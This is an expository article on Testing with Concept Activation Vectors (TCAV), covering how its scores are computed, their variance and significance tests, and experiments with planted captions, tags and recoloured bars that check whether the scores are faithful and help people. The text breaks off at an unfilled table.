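# Are TCAV concept scores correct, and do they help people? Experiments with planted concepts and user studies

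## What a concept score measures and how it can be checked

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how sensitive a neural network's predictions are to a concept that people can name, such as stripes or a written caption. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method with the example of a network that recognises zebras. The score in that example is the share of zebra photographs for which a little more "stripedness" would push the network further towards the answer "zebra". At the time, the common way to explain an image classifier was a saliency map, which marks the pixels to which a prediction is most sensitive. Each map is a local explanation, meaning that it describes a single prediction, so anyone who wants to understand how the network classifies zebras in general has to go through the maps one by one. A TCAV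 score is a global explanation because it gives one number for a whole class of inputs. Researchers have since computed such scores for skin lesions, income records and film reviews.

A TCAV concept score can fail to match what the network relies on, or it can be correct but not help the person reading it. These two failures require different tests, and both kinds of test depend on exactly what the score measures.

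### Activations, logits and gradients

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A neural network does the sorting in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers that a layer produces for a photograph are called the layer's activations. They can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space, so two activations give a point on a sheet of paper and a thousand give a point in a thousand dimensions. At the end, the network produces one raw score per class, called the logit, and its answer is the class with the highest logit.

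The gradient of the zebra logit at a given layer is a list of slopes, one for each activation in that layer. Each slope is the rate at which the logit changes as that activation increases and the others in the layer stay fixed.

### From example pictures to a score

To test stripes against the class "zebra", an analyst works through these steps:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, and a second set of random pictures. The concept pictures need not come from the network's training data, and "striped" need not be one of its classes. For one class Kim and colleagues made do with 30 pictures per concept from an image search.
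2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. This amounts to finding the flat boundary that best separates them.
4. Take the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the concept's side, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector (CAV).
5. For each zebra photograph, compute the gradient of the zebra logit at the same layer and take its dot product with the CAV. The result is the concept sensitivity of that photograph.
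6. Count the share of zebra photographs whose concept sensitivity is positive. This is the TCAV score.

In symbols, let $f_l(x)$ be the activations of layer $l$ for input $x$, let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, from layer $l$ to the logit of class $k$, and let $v_C^l$ be the CAV for concept $C$. Concept sensitivity is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l ,$$

and the TCAV score over the $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of class $k$ is

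$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\, S_{C,k,l}(x_i) > 0 \,\right] ,$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the sensitivity is positive and as 0 if it is not.

Take a layer with only two activations, a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) and five zebra photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient | Concept sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | yes |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | yes |
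| 3 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 | yes |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 | no |
| 5 | (0.1, 0) | 0.06 | yes |

Four of the five are positive, so the score is 0.8. A score near 1 is usually taken to mean that the concept pushes the model towards the class, a score near 0 that it pushes the model away, and a score near 0.5 that it has no consistent effect.

### What the signs leave out

If every gradient is divided by a hundred, the sensitivities become 0.006, 0.008, 0.004, −0.002 and 0.0006. Four of the five are still positive, so the score is still 0.8. A concept that barely changes the logit can therefore get the same score as one that largely determines it, and a score of 0.8 does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the prediction.

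Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that takes magnitude into account. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) explains that TCAV uses only the signs of the derivatives because nobody knows beforehand what scale a given network's derivatives will have. It adds that even a large derivative doesn't show that a concept has a large effect on the prediction, because the derivative is the slope at a single point. Following that slope might raise the predicted probability from 0.1 to 0.9, or only from 0.9 to 0.92.

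In many image classifiers, only an averaging step and a linear step remain after the last big layer, so the gradient there is the same for every image. Every image then has the same concept sensitivity, and because the score counts only signs, it must be exactly 0 or 1. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) observed this with two standard architectures in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. In their runs of Captum, a software library that includes TCAV, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. A score of 1 at such a layer means only that the angle between the CAV and the gradient is less than 90 degrees, so even an angle of 89 degrees is enough.

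Scores can also change from one run to the next, because each run draws new random pictures and produces a slightly different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of the CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirmed it on images, tables, text and image-text models. But the variance of the score often levels off as N grows, which they attribute to inputs whose concept sensitivity is close to zero. If the example had a sixth photograph, with gradient (0.8, −0.6), its sensitivity would be exactly 0, so it would not count as positive and the score would be 4/6, or 0.67. Changing the CAV slightly, to (0.61, 0.79), would raise that sensitivity to 0.014 and the score to 0.83. Using more random pictures makes such changes in the CAV smaller, but even a tiny change can make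 a photograph with zero sensitivity count as positive.

Wenkmann and Garreau advise splitting the random pictures over several runs and averaging the scores. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree. They recommend using all the examples to compute a single, steadier CAV and replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, $\Phi(\alpha S)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half where the sensitivity $S$ is zero. Under their statistical model, this can reproduce the averaged score with about a third less variance. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Wenkmann and Garreau were looking for the best way to compute the existing score, while Schnoor and colleagues changed the score itself.

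With α fixed at 5, the smooth curve makes the score depend on the size of the gradients. The five photographs above score 0.75, and the same photographs with gradients a hundred times smaller score 0.51. For whole classes, however, Schnoor and colleagues recommend first dividing each sensitivity by its standard deviation across possible CAVs. That standard deviation shrinks along with the gradient, so the hundredfold difference cancels out. The recommended score is better behaved and expresses how sure one can be of the sensitivity's sign, but it does not measure how much the concept matters.

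### The significance test and its two versions

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, and even a CAV trained on two random sets produces a score. Kim and colleagues therefore proposed a test. The analyst trains many CAVs, typically 500, each with the same concept pictures and a fresh batch of random ones, and computes a TCAV score from each. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5. Kim and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter when an analyst tests several hypotheses. The p-value has to fall below α/m, where α is the significance level and m is the number of hypotheses. They used m = 2, which lowers a threshold of 0.05 to 0.025. In their zebra analysis, "dotted" failed the test, although it had scored high at one layer.

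Schrouff and colleagues, whose team included two of TCAV's original authors, report that the released code instead compares the concept's scores with the scores of random CAVs, and that the fixed value of 0.5 appears only in the TCAV paper. They followed the code, as did Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) in *Explaining Explainability*, who used 30 CAVs per concept, a t-test that allows the two groups to differ in variance, and a threshold of 0.01. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues found that the random CAVs' average score is often very close to 0.5. When it is, both tests compare the concept's scores with nearly the same value, but only the comparison with random CAVs accounts for how much chance scores vary.

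Whether a concept passes the test also depends on the number of runs. Suppose a concept's scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. When tested against 0.5, the concept passes with 500 runs, where the t statistic is about 4.5, but fails with 30, where it is about 1.1. Practice varies a good deal, and Kim and colleagues' instructions for their code include an example call with the number of random experiments set to 2.

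Either version of the test shows only that the results are consistent across runs. All the runs share the same concept pictures, so if every striped picture happens to show an animal outdoors, all 500 CAVs will partly represent "outdoors". Passing the test also does not prove that the model uses the concept, and Schrouff and colleagues later found concepts that passed although the model did not use them.

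One difficulty is that a network can encode a concept without using it. Schnoor and colleagues distinguish encoding from use. If the linear classifier in step 3 accurately separates the concept pictures from the random ones, the layer encodes the concept. Concept sensitivity should reveal whether the prediction depends on the concept, but we can only confirm that it does so by measuring that dependence independently.

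### Faithful, convincing, helpful

Much of the early evidence for TCAV was that its results made sense. Kim and colleagues found high scores for red in fire engines, stripes in zebras and huskies in dogsleds. These results are reassuring mostly because people would have guessed them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reasons. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator trained on human-written explanations to give a reason for each of a model's decisions. Its reasons will sound good, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the model made those decisions. People have no reason to doubt an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider this combination possibly the worst case.

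Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, and their results show how strong expert agreement can be as evidence. For grade 4, the concepts that doctors use for diagnosis scored high. This agreement is weak evidence, since the model could have relied on something else that occurs with those concepts. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade also scored rather high, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. This is stronger evidence because the surprising score fits an independent fact about the model's errors. But it comes from one concept in one model, and only one doctor looked at it.

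A faithful score may still not help a reader who mistakes 0.8 for a percentage of importance, or who needs to know about a particular patient. To test whether the score helps, researchers have to give people the explanation and measure whether they do better with it.

### Three ways to get a ground truth

Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, that their conclusions vary from task to task, and that validation remains an open problem. Planting a concept makes testing easier because experimenters control the feature they add to the training data. They then measure, without using the explanation, how much the trained model relies on that feature, and this measurement is the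 ground truth.

One way to check a score is to **remove the concept**. Researchers train a model on data that contain the planted feature, then test it on inputs without it. If accuracy collapses, the model needed the feature. Kim and colleagues did this with captions written on photographs. The test can miss a concept that the model uses but does not need. For example, a model that can recognise a cucumber from either the picture or the word "cucumber" will stay accurate without the word, even if the word influenced its predictions when present.

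One check is to make the caption conflict with the image, for example by writing "cab" on a photograph of a cucumber, and see which one the model's answer follows. This exposes a redundant model, one that can use either signal, because its answer can now match only one of them. The drawback is that the input is unnatural. If captions and images always agreed in training, the model never learned what to do when they disagree. The result also shows only which signal prevails in a conflict, not how much each contributes on ordinary inputs.

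One check is to **edit only the concept and compare the model's outputs**, recording the difference $h_k(x_{\text{with}}) - h_k(x_{\text{without}})$. The average difference over many inputs is the concept's causal effect. In principle this is the best of these measurements, but in practice it depends on the edit changing nothing else. Rahman and colleagues built an image generator with seven adjustable clinical features of skin lesions, and turned one up while holding the other six, the starting noise and the target colour constant. Turning up pigmentation raised a separate evaluator's reading for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but it also raised the reading for blue-whitish veil, a different feature, by 7.2.

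They also tested their methods on classifiers they had trained to detect a single feature, so they knew the right answer in advance. The first attempt failed because blue-whitish veil is so rare in the data that images with high and low veil labels hardly differed in veil (0.33 standard deviations) and differed far more in blood vessels (1.22). The classifier instead learned the features that were correlated with the label. TCAV still detected veil, because its concept images came from the same faulty labels.

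When Rahman and colleagues matched the images on the other features, the editing method recovered the right feature in all 16 classifiers and TCAV did so in 11. They used their own variant of TCAV, and some of the layers were ones where every score is 0 or 1, so the gap does not discredit TCAV in general. The veil classifier shows more generally that a ground truth can also be wrong, and that when it shares its labels with the explanation, the two will agree despite the error.

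The units also differ. Removing a concept gives a drop in accuracy and editing it gives a change in the logit, while a TCAV score is a share of positive signs. Under the formula, a concept with a tiny but uniform effect should get a score of 1, even though removing it might not reduce the model's accuracy at all. That score is calculated correctly, so an experimenter who calls it wrong is objecting to its use as a measure of importance, which is how most people use it.

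### Tests with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations of explanations into three levels, and researchers who test concept scores have adopted their scheme. (The Kim is Been Kim, first author of the TCAV paper.)

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal criterion and measures the explanation against it, for example by comparing TCAV scores with the ground truth for a planted concept. Such tests cost little and are easy to repeat, but Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them mainly for methods that have already done well in studies with people, or that are too immature to justify such studies.

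In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. They don't need to be experts, which makes larger samples affordable. They might choose the better of two explanations, or work out what would have to change in an input to change the model's output. In a simulation task, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Simulation needs a comparison group that gets no explanation, because anyone who knows that a model is usually right can predict most of its answers by solving the task themselves.

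Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users on the job they would use it for, such as doctors making diagnoses. It measures whether they do that job better, for example by finding more errors or discriminating less. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. This level of evaluation is the most expensive and gives the most direct evidence.

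They argue that the levels inform one another, because a simplified task is worth running only if it keeps what matters about the real one, and a formal criterion is worth using only if doing well on it goes with doing well in practice. Schrouff and colleagues placed their work on this scale in 2021. They had compared concept scores with known answers on synthetic images and run a simulation task with machine-learning researchers and practitioners. They left tests on a real task as a possibility for later.

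## Captions and tags on photographs

Kim and colleagues, who invented TCAV, were the first to test it with a planted concept. In the 2018 version of their paper, they wrote a word on each photograph in a small data set, so that a network could learn to classify by the object, the word or both. By varying how often the word correctly named the object, they produced networks that relied on the word to different degrees, and checked whether the concept scores differed in the same way.

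### Three classes and four networks

Kim and colleagues arbitrarily chose zebra, cab and cucumber as the classes and wrote the caption at the bottom of the picture. A noise parameter, p, set how reliable the captions were, but the paper describes it inconsistently. One sentence defines p as the probability that the caption agrees with the class, so captions would be perfect at p = 1. In the examples right after it, captions are perfect at p = 0, where every picture of a cab has "cab" written on it. At p = 0.3, each picture has a 30% chance that a random word such as "rabbit" replaces the correct one. The rest of the experiment follows the examples, so p is the share of captions replaced.

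If the random words never included "zebra", "cab" or "cucumber", then a picture captioned "cucumber" always showed a cucumber, whatever the noise level p. Raising p would then have made captions that named the class rarer but no less reliable. At p = 1 no caption identified the class, so the network could learn only from the object.

Kim and colleagues trained four networks, each with a different p, and tested them on photographs without captions. They call the accuracy on these photographs an approximated ground truth.

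To compute the scores, they needed one CAV for the image and one for the caption. They made the image CAVs from each class's own photographs. For the caption CAVs, they kept the caption and randomly shuffled all the other pixels, which destroys the object but leaves the word legible. If the photographs behind an image CAV still had their captions, that CAV would partly represent the word. Shuffled pixels look like television static, so if the comparison pictures were ordinary photographs, the linear classifier could have separated the two sets by the static alone. The "image concept" is also the whole appearance of an object, such as a cucumber, which is much coarser than stripes or a particular kind of aneurysm.

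All four networks still recognised cabs without captions. Kim and colleagues concluded that for this class the networks used the image more than the caption at every noise level, and the TCAV score for the image was high, as it should have been. For cucumbers, the networks trained with less reliable captions were more accurate on caption-free pictures, and their TCAV scores for the image were also higher.

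The cucumber results are better evidence than the cab results. A method that gave every image concept a high score would have matched the cab results perfectly, but it would have failed on cucumbers, where the right answer changed from one network to the next. Still, this is one trend across four networks, one per noise level, so chance differences in training could account for some of it. Kim and colleagues report results for two of the three classes. They describe the match in words and a chart but give no statistic for how close it is.

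### Fifty crowd workers and one doctor

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could learn the same thing from saliency maps, the obvious alternative. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and used the networks with 0% and 100% noise. They made the maps with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image.

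Each worker did six tasks about a single network in random order, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of map. Each task showed four pictures with their maps. The worker rated how important the image and the caption were to the network, each on a ten-point scale, and then rated their own confidence on a five-point scale. In total, the workers saw 60 different pictures and 120 different maps.

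Workers using the maps correctly identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Fifty workers did six tasks each, and guessing on all 300 answers would usually give a score between 44% and 56%. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Whenever one kind of map led people to the right concept, the other kind did not, so the average could be near 50% even if nobody was guessing. Kim and colleagues also compared the two importance ratings within each condition. In more than half of the conditions, the workers' ratings either did not differ significantly or favored the wrong concept. For cabs, workers who judged the network with 0% noise thought the caption mattered more, and those who judged the network with 100% noise saw no difference.

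These results do not show that TCAV helps people, because the workers saw saliency maps but no TCAV scores. Kim and colleagues compared the workers' readings of the maps with the ground truth, but they compared the TCAV scores with it directly, so no worker had to work out what a score of 0.8 means. A fair comparison would have given a second group of workers the scores and asked them the same questions.

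The paper's evidence about someone using TCAV comes from the doctor who looked at the results for the diabetic eye disease model. After seeing that one type of aneurysm had an unexpectedly high score for grade 1, she said she would like to tell the model to give it less weight there. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that TCAV may help experts interpret and fix errors.

Her comment suggests that she understood the score well enough to propose a repair. But the paper doesn't report trying the repair, so we don't know whether it would have reduced the errors. She also had no task that could show whether the scores helped her perform better. She might have reached the same view from the errors alone, since a model that often classifies mild disease as moderate is probably giving too much weight to signs of moderate disease.

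### Letter tags in place of captions

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-TCAV*, ran a new version of the caption experiment and checked it against a different ground truth. They kept the three classes, with "taxi" in place of "cab", but used tags instead of the captions Kim's group had used. Each tag is a letter in a coloured square, placed at random in the picture and varying randomly in size. They made five versions of the data set, with tags on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the images, and trained one network on each.

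The tags in the training data were always right. The text on a picture labelled "rabbit" helps a network classify it about as little as having no tag would, so a data set in which 75% of the pictures are tagged is close to a caption data set with p = 0.25.

De Santis and colleagues used a conflict test as the ground truth, putting the wrong tag on 200 test images per class. They took a drop in accuracy to mean that the tag mattered more than the object.

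| Class | Tag in training | Wrong tag in the test | Accuracy with the wrong tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber | C, cyan | T | Fell fastest as the share of tags rose; most images came out as taxis |
| Taxi | T, magenta | Z | Stayed high until every training image had a tag |
| Zebra | Z, purple | C | Fell as the share of tags rose |

Accuracy on taxis stayed high because they were given the Z tag, which had little effect on the networks. The network trained with tags on every image classified anything without a C or a T as a zebra, whether or not it had a Z. Two tags are enough to tell three classes apart, so the network did not need the Z. A Z on a taxi therefore hardly conflicted with the image, and the high accuracy does not show that the networks would have recognised a taxi with a C. De Santis and colleagues used three of the six possible wrong pairings, and the results for each class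 depend on which tag it got.

TCAV did well at identifying which tags mattered. For the network trained without tags, the scores showed high sensitivity to the objects and none to the tags. For the network trained with 100% tags, they showed sensitivity to T and C but not to Z. The Z result is the most impressive. The network did not use the Z, although anyone who knew that every zebra in the training data had a Z on it would have guessed that it did.

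The TCAV scores barely reflected how much the tags mattered. In four of the five networks, the scores for the objects were very similar, although accuracy on the wrongly tagged images varied widely. The C tag got almost the same score in the networks with 25%, 75% and 100% tags, even though the networks with more tags misclassified more zebras with a C on them. Someone with only the TCAV scores would have concluded that the network with 25% tags depended on the C about as much as the one with 100%.

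The choice of layer may have made TCAV look worse than it had to. De Santis and colleagues computed their own method's attributions at the last convolutional layer, before an averaging step. If they also computed TCAV there, and only a linear step follows the averaging, each run can only give a score of 0 or 1, as in the standard architectures that Rahman and colleagues examined. An earlier layer might have produced more varied scores.

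### Why removal and conflict disagree

De Santis and colleagues also tested the five networks on images without tags, the kind of test Kim's group had used. The accuracies, from the network with 0% tags to the one with 100%, were 96.5%, 96.2%, 96.2%, 95.2% and 36.2%. The tags barely affected accuracy on these images until every training image had one. The test with wrong tags showed an effect well before that, since even networks trained with tags on a small fraction of the images classified cucumbers as taxis.

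A toy model shows how both can be true. Suppose a class's logit increases by *a* if the photograph shows that class and by *b* if the tag names it.

- On an untagged cucumber, the cucumber logit is a and the others are 0, so the network is right whenever a is above 0.
- On a cucumber with a T, the cucumber logit is a and the taxi logit is b, so the network is right only if a is larger than b.

| Network | a (object) | b (tag) | Without a tag | With a wrong tag | Fall in the logit when a correct tag is removed |
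|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | right | right | 1 |
| B | 4 | 6 | right | wrong | 6 |
| C | 0 | 6 | guesses | wrong | 6 |

Network B can recognise cucumbers in untagged photographs, but when a photograph has a tag, it classifies by the tag. Measuring accuracy on untagged photographs does not distinguish B from A. Testing with wrong tags distinguishes B from A, but not from C.

TCAV scores group these networks the same way the removal test does. In both A and B, more "cucumber" in the activations raises the cucumber logit, so the concept sensitivity is positive for every image and the score is 1. The object has no effect only in C. The real networks followed this pattern. The first four had nearly the same scores for the objects and nearly the same accuracy without tags. De Santis and colleagues cite the accuracies without tags as evidence that the scores hardly changed because most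 of the networks really were sensitive to the objects.

So whether the TCAV scores look right depends on which of the two ground truths they are compared with. A high score for the object correctly indicates that the network can use the object, but it is misleading as a guide to whether the object or the tag will determine the network's prediction.

This weakens part of the 2018 result. Kim and colleagues inferred from high accuracy on caption-free cabs that the networks used the image more than the caption. But that accuracy shows only that the networks could recognise a cab without a caption. They may have been like A or like B, and nobody tested them on cabs captioned "cucumber", which could have distinguished the two. The cucumber result is better supported at low noise, because a network that fails without captions must have needed them. Results for the network with 100% noise are also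 better supported, because it had no useful captions to learn from. At noise levels in between, a network that does well without captions could be of either type.

The crowd workers' score depends on the same ground truth. Those who looked at maps for cabs in the network with 0% noise judged that the caption mattered more, and Kim and colleagues counted this as wrong. If that network was like B, both the maps and the workers were right. But this can't explain the answers about the network with 100% noise. Random words couldn't have helped that network identify cabs, yet workers saw no difference between image and caption. Part of the case against saliency maps therefore still holds, but the figure of 52% is less certain than it appears.

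The 2018 test could also have measured each network's accuracy on pictures with a caption and shuffled pixels, which would have shown whether the caption was enough without the object. This would have taken little extra work, because the caption CAVs were made from such pictures. A network that does well with only the caption and with only the object has learned two ways to reach the answer. Only pictures whose caption and object conflict, or a measurement finer than accuracy, can then show which one the network relies on more.

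The last column of the table gives one such measurement, the drop in the logit when a correct tag is removed. The drop is 1 in network A and 6 in network B, though neither network changes its answer. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of how visual cues influence a classifier from layer to layer, defines reliance in roughly this way. It compares an image with a copy that lacks only the cue, and counts the cue as evidence for a class if the model's support for that class is lower on the copy. It keeps only cases where support falls by more than a threshold, and discards those where the edit failed or visibly damaged the rest of the image. This kind of removal test would have distinguished A from B without any unnatural images.

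### Objections to each ground truth

Researchers have also criticized conflict tests, mostly in a long debate about whether image classifiers rely on shape or texture. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed networks images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. The networks usually classified the images by texture, while people classified them by shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that a cue can determine the classification in such a test because it is more salient, even if it is no more useful on ordinary images. The texture in the 2019 images covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage.

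Burgert and colleagues weakened one type of information in the images at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. A standard network kept 80% of its original accuracy after they smoothed away texture, but 28% after they cut the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

Their objection also applies to the tags. A bright magenta square with a letter in it is very salient, so a network that relies on the tag in a photograph of a cucumber may do so only because the tag is the stronger signal.

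The removal result on shape and texture did not stand for long. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, pointed out that a larger fall in accuracy can mean that the model relied more on the missing feature, or just that the edit did more damage. To put the edits on one scale, they measured how well simple hand-made image features still separate the categories. If J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, the damage is

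$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{edited}}}{J_{\text{clean}}} ,$$

which is 0 when the edit leaves the categories as separable as before. When they compared edits with similar damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurred texture than from distorted shape, the reverse of the earlier conclusion. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffled grid with a gentler distortion, so the matching may not account for the whole reversal.

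They argue that removal and conflict tests need not contradict each other, because they measure different things. Removal is better suited to planted captions than to shape and texture, because removing the caption leaves an ordinary photograph with all the information about the cucumber intact. Removing the cucumber and leaving the caption changes the photograph much more. Any claim that a network used the image "more than" the caption compares two things that have no common scale, and the caption experiment does not provide one.

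### Adding magnitude to the score

De Santis and colleagues designed the tag experiment to test Visual-TCAV, their own method, which keeps the CAV and replaces the count of signs with an estimate of how much the concept contributes to the logit. It uses integrated gradients, one of the two methods behind the crowd workers' saliency maps, but applies it to the activations of a layer instead of the pixels. The calculation starts with all the layer's activations at zero, raises them in small steps to their actual values, and adds up the gradients on the way. With $f$ for the activations and $h_k$ for the rest of the network up to the logit of class $k$, activation $i$ gets

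$$\mathrm{IG}_i = f_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial h_k(t f)}{\partial f_i}\, dt ,$$

and these amounts add up to $h_k(f) - h_k(0)$, the whole change in the logit between the zero point and the real image. The method then uses the CAV to estimate how much of that change belongs to the concept, and to draw a map of where in the picture the network recognises it.

Following the whole path also avoids a problem with slopes at a single point. Suppose the logit rises by 10 as a stripe-related activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If a zebra photograph has an activation of 2, the slope there is zero, so TCAV does not count the photograph as positive, even though the stripes raised the logit by 10. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope between 0 and 2, which is 5, by the distance of 2, and credits the stripes with all 10 points.

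The method can also explain single predictions, which a TCAV score cannot, because it measures each concept's contribution for each image. In one example, a network misclassified an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. Averaging the contributions over 200 images of a class gives a global explanation.

In the tag experiment, the attributions followed the accuracy on wrongly tagged images more closely than the TCAV scores did. The attribution for the zebra rose and fell with accuracy, and the attribution for the C tag moved the opposite way. In the network with 100% tags, the attributions for the Z tag and the taxi were both close to zero. De Santis and colleagues computed these attributions on the same wrongly tagged images that supplied the ground truth. This is a sensible check of whether the method can explain the network's answers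 on those images, but it doesn't show whether the attributions are right for correctly tagged images, where the tag and the image agree and accuracy can't reveal which one the network used.

For networks with more than two classes, the method reports only positive contributions, so unlike TCAV it cannot show that a concept counts against a class. The network with 100% tags relied on concepts in this way, recognising zebras by the absence of the C and T tags. A TCAV score near 0 for the T tag on the class "zebra" would show this.

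De Santis and colleagues also repeated the comparison with saliency maps, using OpenAI's language model GPT-5 instead of crowd workers. They used the two extreme networks and 60 pictures of cucumbers and taxis, gave GPT-5 one explanation at a time, and asked which concept had mattered more, the object or the tag.

| Explanation | Correct | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Visual-TCAV | 98.3% | 0.8% |
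| Grad-CAM | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 65.8% | 0.0% |

Grad-CAM is a saliency method that marks regions instead of single pixels. Its result depends partly on the scoring, which counted "don't know" as wrong. When GPT-5 did give an answer using Grad-CAM, it was right about 84% of the time.

The gap is large, but the task was much easier with Visual-TCAV. Its explanations include a figure for each concept's contribution, so the judge could pick the larger of two numbers, whereas with a saliency map it had to interpret bright patches. The figures may well help people too, but the experiment cannot confirm this, because a language model's success at comparing two numbers is not evidence that a person would compare them correctly or know what to do next. The experiment also used only the networks with 0% and 100% tags, where the right answer was clearest, so it does not test the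 new method's ability to register the degrees in between, which is what sets it apart.

De Santis and colleagues also tested larger networks trained on ordinary photographs, which have no planted concept. For 49 pairs of a concept and a class, they gradually subtracted the activations' component along the CAV and measured the logit. In one standard network, the average logit during removal was 14.2 for the concepts ranked first by the method, 18.4 for those ranked second and 18.9 for those ranked third, so removing the top-ranked concepts lowered the logit most. The order was also right in most of the other cases.

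This check needs no special data set, and it measures an effect on the output instead of a slope. But it removes the concept using the same CAV that produced the ranking. If the example pictures for "brass" mostly show shiny objects, the attribution will measure shininess and the check will remove shininess.

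## Coloured bars and pasted objects: concepts the model ignores

The caption and tag experiments mostly tested whether TCAV scores rise when a network relies more on a concept. But someone checking whether a network that recognises doctors responds to gender also needs to trust a neutral result. If a network ignores a concept, the score should be near 0.5. A score near 0 normally means that the concept counts against the class, but Schnoor and colleagues point out that a concept whose sensitivities are all exactly zero also scores 0.

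Three groups tested this between 2019 and 2021 with images they had made. Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, belonged to all three, so she helped produce much of the criticism below.

### Recolouring a bar

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, generated images that each show one bar, red or green, horizontal or vertical. The network had to name the orientation, and colour was the concept. Because a program drew the images, they could redraw any bar in the other colour and leave its position and width alone. The average change in the network's output is what they call the causal concept effect:

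$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I) \mid do(C=1)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(I) \mid do(C=0)\right].$$

Here $f(I)$ is the network's output for image $I$, and $do(C=1)$ means that the experimenter puts the concept into the image rather than selecting images that already have it. Suppose 60% of horizontal bars and 40% of vertical bars are red, and a network sorts them perfectly by orientation. Its average output for "horizontal" will be about 0.6 on red bars and 0.4 on green ones, a difference of 0.2, even if it ignores colour. If the experimenter recoloured the bars instead, the measured effect would be zero.

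Goyal and colleagues trained networks on several versions of the data, which differed in how closely colour went with orientation.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Causal effect of colour | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

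TCAV fails most clearly on the 90/10 network, which gave the same answer whatever the bar's colour, yet had a colour score of 1.0. The 98/2 network did depend on colour but had a slightly lower score, so anyone who used TCAV to decide which of the two networks to investigate would have picked the wrong one.

The scores did better on photographs. Goyal and colleagues pasted an object onto pictures of bathrooms and showers, which they chose because networks easily confuse them. When the rooms were easier to tell apart, the networks tended to ignore the object. Across four versions of the data, the object's causal effect was 0.13, 0.33, 0.60 and 0.69, and the TCAV scores rose in the same order, from 0.72 to 0.94, 0.99 and 1.00. Goyal and colleagues say that TCAV overestimates the concept's importance here, but that is hard to establish because the two measures have different units. The bars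 with zero effect are better evidence, because a neutral score has a known value and TCAV's scores differed from it.

Nobody can redraw an ordinary photograph with one thing changed, so Goyal and colleagues also trained an image generator to produce pairs that differ only in the concept. For the last three rows of the table, this gave effects of 0.44, 0.49 and 0.59, close to the true ones. A second version, which started from existing images and generated only the altered copy, gave 0.04, 0.26 and 0.30. The generator learns from the same biased data and can pick up its correlations, for example by drawing a car when asked for a bicycle. (With text, people can write the altered copy themselves, as in the restaurant reviews discussed later.)

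### How a colour vector comes to point at orientation

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and class probably caused TCAV's error. The concept examples could be one source of the problem. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for orientation (+1 for vertical, −1 for horizontal) and one for colour (+1 for green, −1 for red). The logit for "vertical" depends only on the first, so its gradient is (1, 0) for every image. We can compute the CAV in a common way, by subtracting the average activations of the red examples from those of the green ones.

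| Concept examples drawn from | Average green minus average red | CAV | Sensitivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
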